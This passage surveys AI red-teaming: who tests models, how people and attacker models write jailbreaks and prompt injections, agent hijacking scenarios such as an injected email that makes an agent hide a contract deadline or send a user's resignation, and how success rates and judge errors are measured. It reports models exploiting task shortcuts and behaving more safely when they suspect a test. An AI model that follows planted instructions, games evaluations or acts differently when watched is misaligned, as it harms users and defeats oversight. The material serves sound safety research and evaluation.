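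Ren and colleagues found a more selective version, in which one tester's company looked for "high-quality users", trained them to attack its systems, and placed them among its professional red-teamers because its attacks required large amounts of data. Another participant described a very large outside team that labelled harmful content so that a company could comply with regulations. Those workers judged outputs but did not have to get the system to produce them.

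Crowdworkers are well suited to finding failures that most people can recognise, such as insults, but less suited to judging whether instructions for a chemical process would work. Paying workers per attack may also encourage them to repeat one that succeeded, unless the developer checks for variety.

### Government institutes

Government institutes employ their own testers with public funds. The main ones in the United States and Britain are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both focus particularly on national security, so they are more likely to test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking than, for example, how a chatbot treats teenagers.

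The current American arrangements are voluntary, so an institute that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's consent. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes agreements with both institutes. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop test methods together, including shared datasets and procedures for probing misuse and unexpected behaviour. This should make results easier to reproduce. It also means that Microsoft will help design tests that the government may use on its models, and will know more about what to expect than the target of an ordinary attack would.

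*Red-teaming*, an essay by someone who does this work, praises the UK institute for documenting its methods in a field where people mostly share information on a need-to-know basis. The essay also warns that the field has no agreed standards for access, security or thoroughness, so two exercises on the same model can differ too much for anyone to usefully compare their results.

Public funding frees testers from financial dependence on the developer, but governments have their own priorities and may search for a narrow set of harms. For example, the list of sensitive terms in the study by Ren and colleagues came from government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online.

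### Public contests

SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and DEF CON's AI Village ran the public contest at DEF CON in August 2023, the largest of its kind at the time. The contest included models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Microsoft also participated, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

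Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the eight models. About 2,500 people had queued before the doors opened, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, so the crowd depended somewhat less on who normally attends a hacker conference. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public exercises capture more diverse perspectives than the typical professional red team.

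*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that winners received a graphics card. Anyone who tried every task had less than two and a half minutes for each. This format could find many quick failures, but not those that develop over a long relationship with a chatbot.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the official report's summary. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Contestants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or confidently asserted something false until it agreed. The analysts concluded that innocent users could do the same by accident when telling a chatbot about themselves and their beliefs. When contestants were aggressive, the models mostly matched the harmfulness of the request without escalating,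 and in a few cases calmed the exchange.

These results describe the eight models as a group and cannot be used to rank them. The data did not identify which company supplied each model. Some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others provided systems with extra safeguards. The report's authors included people from Cohere and Google, and the organisers sent the report to their partners, including companies, for review before publication. The authors stated that their analysis was independent.

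The 2024 event at DEF CON was more like a formal process for reporting flaws. Contestants tested OLMo, the Open Language Model, and won cash if they showed that its documentation should give the public more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their reports, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* welcomed the greater emphasis on process and rigour.

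In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run without going through OpenAI. It ran the contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. OpenAI asked for problems such as deception, hidden motives, deliberate underperformance on tests, misuse of tools, and cheating to get a better score. The contest covered deceptive behaviour, which is missing from BeaverTails and HarmBench.

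In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but questioned its scope. The contest gave little emphasis to misinformation, child sexual abuse material or unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Contestants had to find something new, but Weedon could not tell which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Paying only for new findings avoids rewarding thousands of people for the same discovery, but it gives contestants no reason to check whether old problems persist. The manager's instruction to skip published attacks has a similar effect. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would weigh the findings and whether they would lead to changes.

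The number of people who register for a contest can exaggerate how many do any testing. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants completed the introductory task, but only about 34% completed the last one, which had several layers of defence.

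The company Gray Swan tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has run red-teaming contests since September 2024. In October 2026 it relaunched Arena, its contest website, with a $300,000 competition in hijacking AI agents. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Contestants worked in simulated environments that kept their attacks away from real websites and accounts.

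The first Arena competition was fairly easy. Some open models failed within minutes, and even the best-defended ones usually failed within about a day. The top tester on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now take much more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. The site's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep people interested. The new Arena has exercises for beginners, and Gray Swan may invite the best performers to work on tests for real clients.

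Contestants are mostly self-selected, which lets in talented people a developer would not have thought to hire. Self-selection also favours people who enjoy breaking things and can afford to work for a prize they may not win. Many contests use finished models, so the findings come too late to affect the basic design.

### Independence from the developer

In all these arrangements, the developer, not the testers, usually decides whether to repair or release the product. The arrangements differ in who selects the testers, who pays them and who decides whether they have found anything.

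| Form | Who picks the testers | Who pays | Who rules on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted experts | Usually the developer, sometimes an organisation using the model | Usually whoever commissions the test | Usually whoever commissions the test |
| Paid crowd | Developer or its contractor | Developer | Developer, or workers following its instructions |
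| Government institute | The institute | The public | The institute |
| Public contest | Mostly the testers themselves | Sponsors, often developers | Organisers or a panel, sometimes the developer's staff |

Testers can be independent in some ways but not others. Nonprofit groups helped organise DEF CON's 2023 contest, but companies supplied the models and some of the people who wrote the report on it. Microsoft chose the laboratories in its alliance but let them decide how to spend the money it gave them. A government institute can pay its own staff but still have to ask a developer for access to its models.

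Independent testers also tend to get less access. Contestants in Gray Swan's public contests attack only models with safeguards. Its private contests sometimes use models without them, but those testers are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders who want to test a model without its safeguards usually have to accept the developer's terms, unless the model has open weights.

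## How attacks are written, by people and by models

The eight testers of the health-advice chatbot wrote their 400 attacks by hand. Developers that want hundreds of thousands of attacks usually have a model write them, but people still choose the goals and write the attacking model's instructions.

### Attacks written by hand

Anthropic's public collection of 38,961 attacks came from an experiment. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's size or training made it harder to attack. They built assistants with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and prepared each size in four ways:

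- The plain version saw one sample conversation, which showed it the format.
- The prompted version saw fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The filtered version offered only the drafts that a scoring model rated least harmful.
- The RLHF version had practised giving answers that the scoring model rated highly. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the scoring model had learned from crowdworkers' choices between answers.

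The researchers assigned assistants at random and did not tell the crowdworkers which one they had. They asked the crowdworkers to make the assistant behave badly, suggested some topics, and let them choose the method. Before each attack, the crowdworker wrote a short plan. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, after which the crowdworker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted the largest prompted assistant, because the team needed those attacks to train the scoring model.

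In the scoring model's ratings, larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference to the other three types. The fourteen good examples hardly helped, although they had reduced toxic answers in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people in a conversation.

Two facts weaken the evidence about model size. The crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four model types. The RLHF assistants had also been trained to get high scores from the scoring model, so it was likely to rate them well.

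The dataset also had gaps. Crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some reused one template, changing a few words each time. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, even though the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a type of role-play attack that was missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues had deliberately left the instructions open-ended, and they were unsure how much more guidance they should have given.

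### The automated loop

Earlier in 2022, researchers at DeepMind and New York University had used a model to write the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which an attacker model writes a question, the target answers it, and a judge estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the attacker. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

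At first, the attacker had no special training. The researchers had it continue a list of questions until they had half a million different ones. The judge flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers as offensive, which gave them 18,444 failures without anyone writing a question. They then improved the attacker by showing it some of the successful questions or by training it on them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, by trial and error, to write questions that earned a high score from the judge. The most aggressive version got offensive answers more than 40% of the time.

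Changing the judge lets testers look for a different harm. To find leaks of training data, the researchers searched the half-million answers for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the training text, and found them in 1,709 answers. In another test, a simple pattern search found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 answers. Some of the phone numbers belonged to real helplines or hospitals that had nothing to do with the conversation.

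The loop also found failures that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to appear in an offensive answer, and 37 of them never occurred in the comparison dataset of human attacks. The human attackers wrote offensive questions more often, 36% of the time compared with at most 19% for the attacker model. People and models seem to try different kinds of attack, which is a good reason to use both.

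### Why the loop repeats itself

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the attacker's training objective as:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · D(π, π_ref) ]

Here y is the target's answer, R(y) is the judge's harm score for it, and E is the average over the attacks that the attacker writes. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker model, π, has drifted from an ordinary language model, π_ref. The number β sets the weight of the penalty on this drift. The penalty keeps the attacks close to natural language, since the attacker could otherwise learn to write high-scoring gibberish.

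Suppose an attacker can write only four attacks, which an ordinary model would write equally often, and their harm scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Without a penalty, the best policy is to write the first attack every time, because any other would lower the average score. With a weak penalty (β = 0.02), the best policy still uses the first attack about 99% of the time. A strong penalty (β = 1) cuts this to 31%, but the attacker then uses the attack that barely works in about one attempt in seven, and the average score falls to 0.73. A developer would want to know about all three strong attacks, since fixing one may leave the model vulnerable to the other two, but no value of β rewards the attacker specifically for finding all three.

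This collapse happened to Perez and colleagues, who had added the penalty partly to prevent it. When their attacker got offensive answers over 40% of the time, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and about as likely to succeed as questions written by paid people, so the severity of the collapse depends on the strength of the penalty.

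Hong and colleagues point out a second problem: the objective doesn't reward trying new attacks. Once the attacker has found a few that work, training reinforces them, and the attacker may never find others that work equally well. The researchers added a bonus for prompts that differed from all earlier ones in wording and meaning. On small models, their attacker provoked toxic answers at least as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied.

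### Rewarding variety

OpenAI went further by separating what an attack is for from how it works. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model produce thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts at the same goal, and after the first one it earned a diversity reward:

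diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

To measure similarity, the researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They removed the part that reflected the goal, so the attacker had to change its style or tactics to earn the reward. They multiplied this reward by the score for success, so an attack had to do well on both. They also penalised length, because adding irrelevant text could otherwise make an attack seem different.

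They tried the method on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and compared it with simpler ones. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
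| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced attacks that nearly always succeeded but were almost identical. The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. However, results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the novelty bonus, and its attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

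These success rates come from a general filter for unsafe content. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had produced the particular harm in the goal, the versions with repeated attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacker had mostly learned to set off the filter without pursuing the harm in its goal, so the method varied the style of the attacks more than the harms they exposed. It did better at hijacking, where the only test of success was the question specific to each goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker.

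### How instructions change the results

Even in an automated exercise, somebody has to tell the attacker what to do. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. They found that the instructions ranged from one sentence to several hundred words, and that some did not define what counted as harmful.

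They then tested how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five targets, for 22,500 attempts in all.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Including definitions of harm lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Naming a broad type of harm worked slightly better than naming a specific one, except for psychological harm, where the most specific instructions worked best. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

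The results for examples and definitions are less certain. There were only five sets of instructions, and each either had them or didn't, so something else about those sets could explain the difference. But the researchers controlled the type of harm and the level of detail, and a second run with a stronger attacker gave the same overall pattern. A developer that reports few failures should therefore publish its instructions, or at least describe them, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

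### Attacks on agents that use tools

An attacker can test a chatbot just by writing messages, but testing whether someone can hijack an agent also requires building a scenario for the agent to work in. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe how Gray Swan built 41 scenarios with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Each has an innocent task from a user, a place where an attacker could plant text (such as an email or a web page), and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

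In a public contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the agent's final message hid this from the user. Every model failed at least occasionally. Successes accumulated at about the same rate throughout, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks, but they may not have been finding new ones. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted again, and some general strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios.

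Contestants knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to make the agent take, but they had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes planted instructions that stay in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. A one-turn test cannot detect these.

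Automated methods now build scenarios as well. *X-AgentRed* (2026) starts with a map of which tools depend on which others, picks combinations that cross several services, and then writes a scenario for each. The variety of scenarios comes from the map, so it depends less on whether the attacker model generates a new approach.

OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker can try an idea in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before settling on one. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the attack led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming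 or in outside reports. OpenAI used these strategies to retrain the agent.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Their results imply that testers less capable than their target will find fewer of its weaknesses. Better access may partly make up for lower capability. OpenAI's attacker could read reasoning that the company hides from users, so an equally skilled outsider would be at a disadvantage.

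Developers also use models to find attacks and improve defenses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used an in-house attacker model to strengthen GPT-5.6 against hijacking and did not release the attacker. According to Skye and Eam (2026) in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Anthropic's Anvil uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards.

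Automation also helps outsiders. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones (69.5% against 47.6%). People who can automate an attack may be more skilled to begin with, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

### The dispute over jailbreak papers

Now that attacks are easy to produce, researchers disagree about whether to keep publishing new ones. Javier Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) argues that most jailbreak papers no longer teach anything, and compares them to work on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for ever higher scores. Early jailbreak papers showed that refusal training fails when someone changes the form of a request, and that models can find such failures automatically. Many later papers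 raised the success rate of attacks on a known weakness by a few points.

Rando compared jailbreaks to the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. After one paper made that attack famous, the influential work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or defended against it, and security researchers did not publish hundreds more examples of the same attack. By the same standard, a jailbreak paper is worth writing if it breaks a defence that others believed was strong, or reveals a weakness in a new kind of system. Rando also observed that researchers still tested defences with one of the early automated attacks and mostly ignored its slightly better successors.

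Rando also collected replies from colleagues. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Others thought that even small improvements bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed with the second point, but would rather see those people work on more promising problems. Another reply was that models have become harder to break in practice. Rando attributed most of this to the extra, secret safeguards that companies put around their models. These safeguards protect users but make it harder for researchers to tell whether the models themselves have improved.

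Dziemian and colleagues give a different reason to keep collecting attacks: fixed test sets soon go out of date. New attacks have broken defences that scored perfectly on earlier tests, so the team plans to repeat its contest with new scenarios and models. This is compatible with Rando's argument, which is about what deserves a research paper. A developer needs to know about any variation of an attack that still works on its product, even if it teaches other researchers nothing.

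Developers also use attacks as training data, but adding more may not help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times.

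## Scoring the results and what a score can show

The health-advice chatbot's attack success rate of 9% was the share of attempts that worked, with 36 harmful outputs in 400 conversations. Many research papers instead use the term for the share of forbidden requests, such as a request for a dose above the maximum on the label, for which at least one attempt worked. Suppose the chatbot's testers had pursued 40 requests and made ten attempts at each. The rate per attempt would still be 9%, but the rate per request would be 10% if the 36 harmful outputs came from only four requests and 90% if they came from 36 different requests.

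### Repeated attempts

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the next), the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, a single attempt fails 99% of the time, and the probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An attacker who can try 200 times therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. For the same chatbot, a developer could correctly report a success rate of 1% per attempt or 87% over 200 attempts.

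Real results tend to rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a Gray Swan test in which attackers tried to hijack an older Anthropic model. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the result for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent and equally likely to work |
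|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 200 attempts at each request, only about 49% of them will have succeeded at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary from one request to another.

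Some scenarios can be much harder to attack than others, as a test in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows. Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts to hijack a coding agent in each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. If every scenario had been equally hard, at least one attempt would have succeeded in nearly all 40, but in 13 of them all 200 attempts failed. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose only from 27 to 31.

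Skilled testers learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent either. Suppose a tester's first ten attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and what the tester learns from them raises the chance to 20% for each of the next ten. The tester will succeed at least once about 90% of the time, but applying the formula to the original 1% would give only 18%. The formula can therefore overstate a model's safety when testers learn, although it understates safety when targets are uneven. When testers repeat themselves without learning, 200 rewordings of one idea may be worth only a few separate tries.

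### Errors by the judge

A judge will miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. If h is the true rate of harmful answers, c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average:

reported rate = c × h + f × (1 − h)

If 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the true rate is 2%. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers flags 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 harmless answers, that adds about 29. The reported rate is then 4.7%, more than double the true one, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If engineers halve the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%, and a model that gave no harmful answers would still score 3%.

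Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

h = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. It requires people to label a sample of answers by hand and check how often the judge agrees with them.

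The size of that sample matters a lot when harm is rare. Suppose people check 200 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged six of them, or 3%. With so few errors, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected rate of harm is 3.8% if the false-alarm rate is 1.4%, and zero if it is 4.7% or more. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a margin of error that covers both the test and the hand-labelled sample.

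Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the correction fails in two situations. When the judge is weak, c and f are close together, so the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error. The correction can also fail when evaluators measure a judge's errors on one model and use them to correct another model's score. When Fiedler did this with biology exam questions, the corrected scores gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

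Simple judges can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online and translates the answers back into English. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

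Two judges can also reach the same total while disagreeing about individual answers. The model that judged the health-advice chatbot flagged 52 conversations, and the pharmacists flagged 36. The model may have caught all 36 and added 16 false alarms, or missed ten and added 26. Only a comparison of individual conversations would show how far the two agreed.

### Comparing one score with another

Developers use attack success rates to show that a new model is safer than the last, and researchers use them to show that a new attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who all work at Microsoft, argue that these rates often cannot support such claims. For a fair comparison, they say, both rates must estimate the same thing, and each must measure it validly. They give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would accept a new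 treatment as better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

One of their examples is a published comparison between two ways of attacking Llama 2, a Meta model. The newer method had a success rate of 89%, and the older one, from the paper that introduced AdvBench, had 31%. But the researchers collected 392 answers to each request with the newer method and used the one that looked most harmful, while the older method got a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore can't show whether the newer method is better.

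Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much an attacker could achieve by repetition alone. They sent the same 160 requests, without changing them, to a version of Llama 2 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts, the best method reached 88% on that model and most stayed below 60%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different judges and Chouldechova and colleagues had made the model's choice of words unusually random. Nguyen and colleagues used a common default setting for randomness. None of their 50 unchanged requests worked on Llama 2 in a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each, their stricter judge counted 50% as successes, and a rough check by hand gave about 42%. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should therefore compare it with sending the unchanged request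 equally often.

Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for one that wraps it in a story. They then gave the story method five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one. With these changes, the story method scored 66% and the rewriting method 16%. Cutting the searches removed starting points as well as attempts, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of answers alone.

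The requests may also be a poor measure of harm. The 160 requests were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and judged that a helpful answer would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests may just mean that the model is useful.

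Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so that model scores 46%. For the second model those rates are 90% and 30%, so it scores 60%. They also cite a study of real models in which a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

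Many of these examples involve old models, but newer models have the same problem. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the automated attacker in the coding test. It did better on a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5. The collection also covers tasks other than coding, so both results can be right, and neither model is more robust on every test. Anthropic itself warns against relying on fixed collections.

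Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red-teaming aims only to find examples of bad behaviour, and one confirmed example proves that the weakness exists, however many attempts it took.

### Scale AI's test of help with hacking

Scale AI, which built the platform for DEF CON's 2023 contest, ran a test in September 2026 that addresses some of these problems. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it was more useful for attack than for defence and was specific enough to act on.

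The worst model, which has open weights, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. A rate below 1% means at most 18 violations in 1,849 answers, so the judge can hardly have raised many false alarms on those two models. It could still have missed harmful answers, since those would not be counted in the total.

For its wider red-teaming, Scale scores the request and the answer separately. Graders first rate how harmful the request is without seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer can make the request look worse. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only needs a target. The two ratings together determine how serious the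 finding is. For example, a working tool that scans for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

This suits cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Scale also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. It writes up the same topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. But the 44% comes from a simpler yes-or-no test and does not show how many violations were critical.

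The prompts were also single messages. Oathout and colleagues point out that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and they recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code. The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in either situation. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it gains if buyers believe that models need checking. The gap between 44% and less than 1% is too wide to be due to chance, but another set of prompts could give quite different rates.

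### Effort, software and refusals

A model working as an agent depends on the software around it, often called a harness, which gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside testers to decide what claim they want to support before choosing a harness. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest setup a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and effort the same. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker the safeguards are supposed to stop.

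A score also depends on how much effort the test allows the model. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model could use up to 10 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit to 100 million improved performance by as much as 59%, and the model was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound, since the test ended before the model had reached its best.

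Software can also strengthen an attack. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts found a universal jailbreak. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the jailbreak throughout long conversations. A test with single handwritten prompts could have missed how well the jailbreak worked at scale.

OpenAI also wants testers to report the expected cost of a successful attack where they can measure it. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which a criminal might pay for a valuable target. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) similarly proposes a score that gives less credit to attacks that needed more queries. Such a score helps to compare attacks, but a developer should still take seriously an expensive attack that could do great damage.

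A refusal counts as a success for the developer when testers are measuring safeguards, but when they are measuring ability, it hides what the model could have done. OpenAI therefore asks testers to report how many tasks refusals spoiled. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours.

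The playbook's advice is sound, although OpenAI has a stake in it. The playbook recommends running at least a baseline through Codex, an OpenAI product, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a risk. The warning is correct if no real attacker could match that budget. But whoever sets the budget can influence the result, so a report should explain why its limit matches what the attackers in the threat model could spend.

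### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a robot, and used the models' written reasoning to identify when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests will make models look safer than they are in use. But suspicion may not be the cause, because the most blatant dangers may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct response, but it still poured the liquid.

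Experiments that change what a model believes should give better evidence, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often some models acted covertly. In some open-weight models, the same kind of change had little or no effect on answers. The paper also cites research suggesting that a model that learned about tests during training may act more safely without mentioning them. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model was unaware of a test just because its reasoning never mentioned one.

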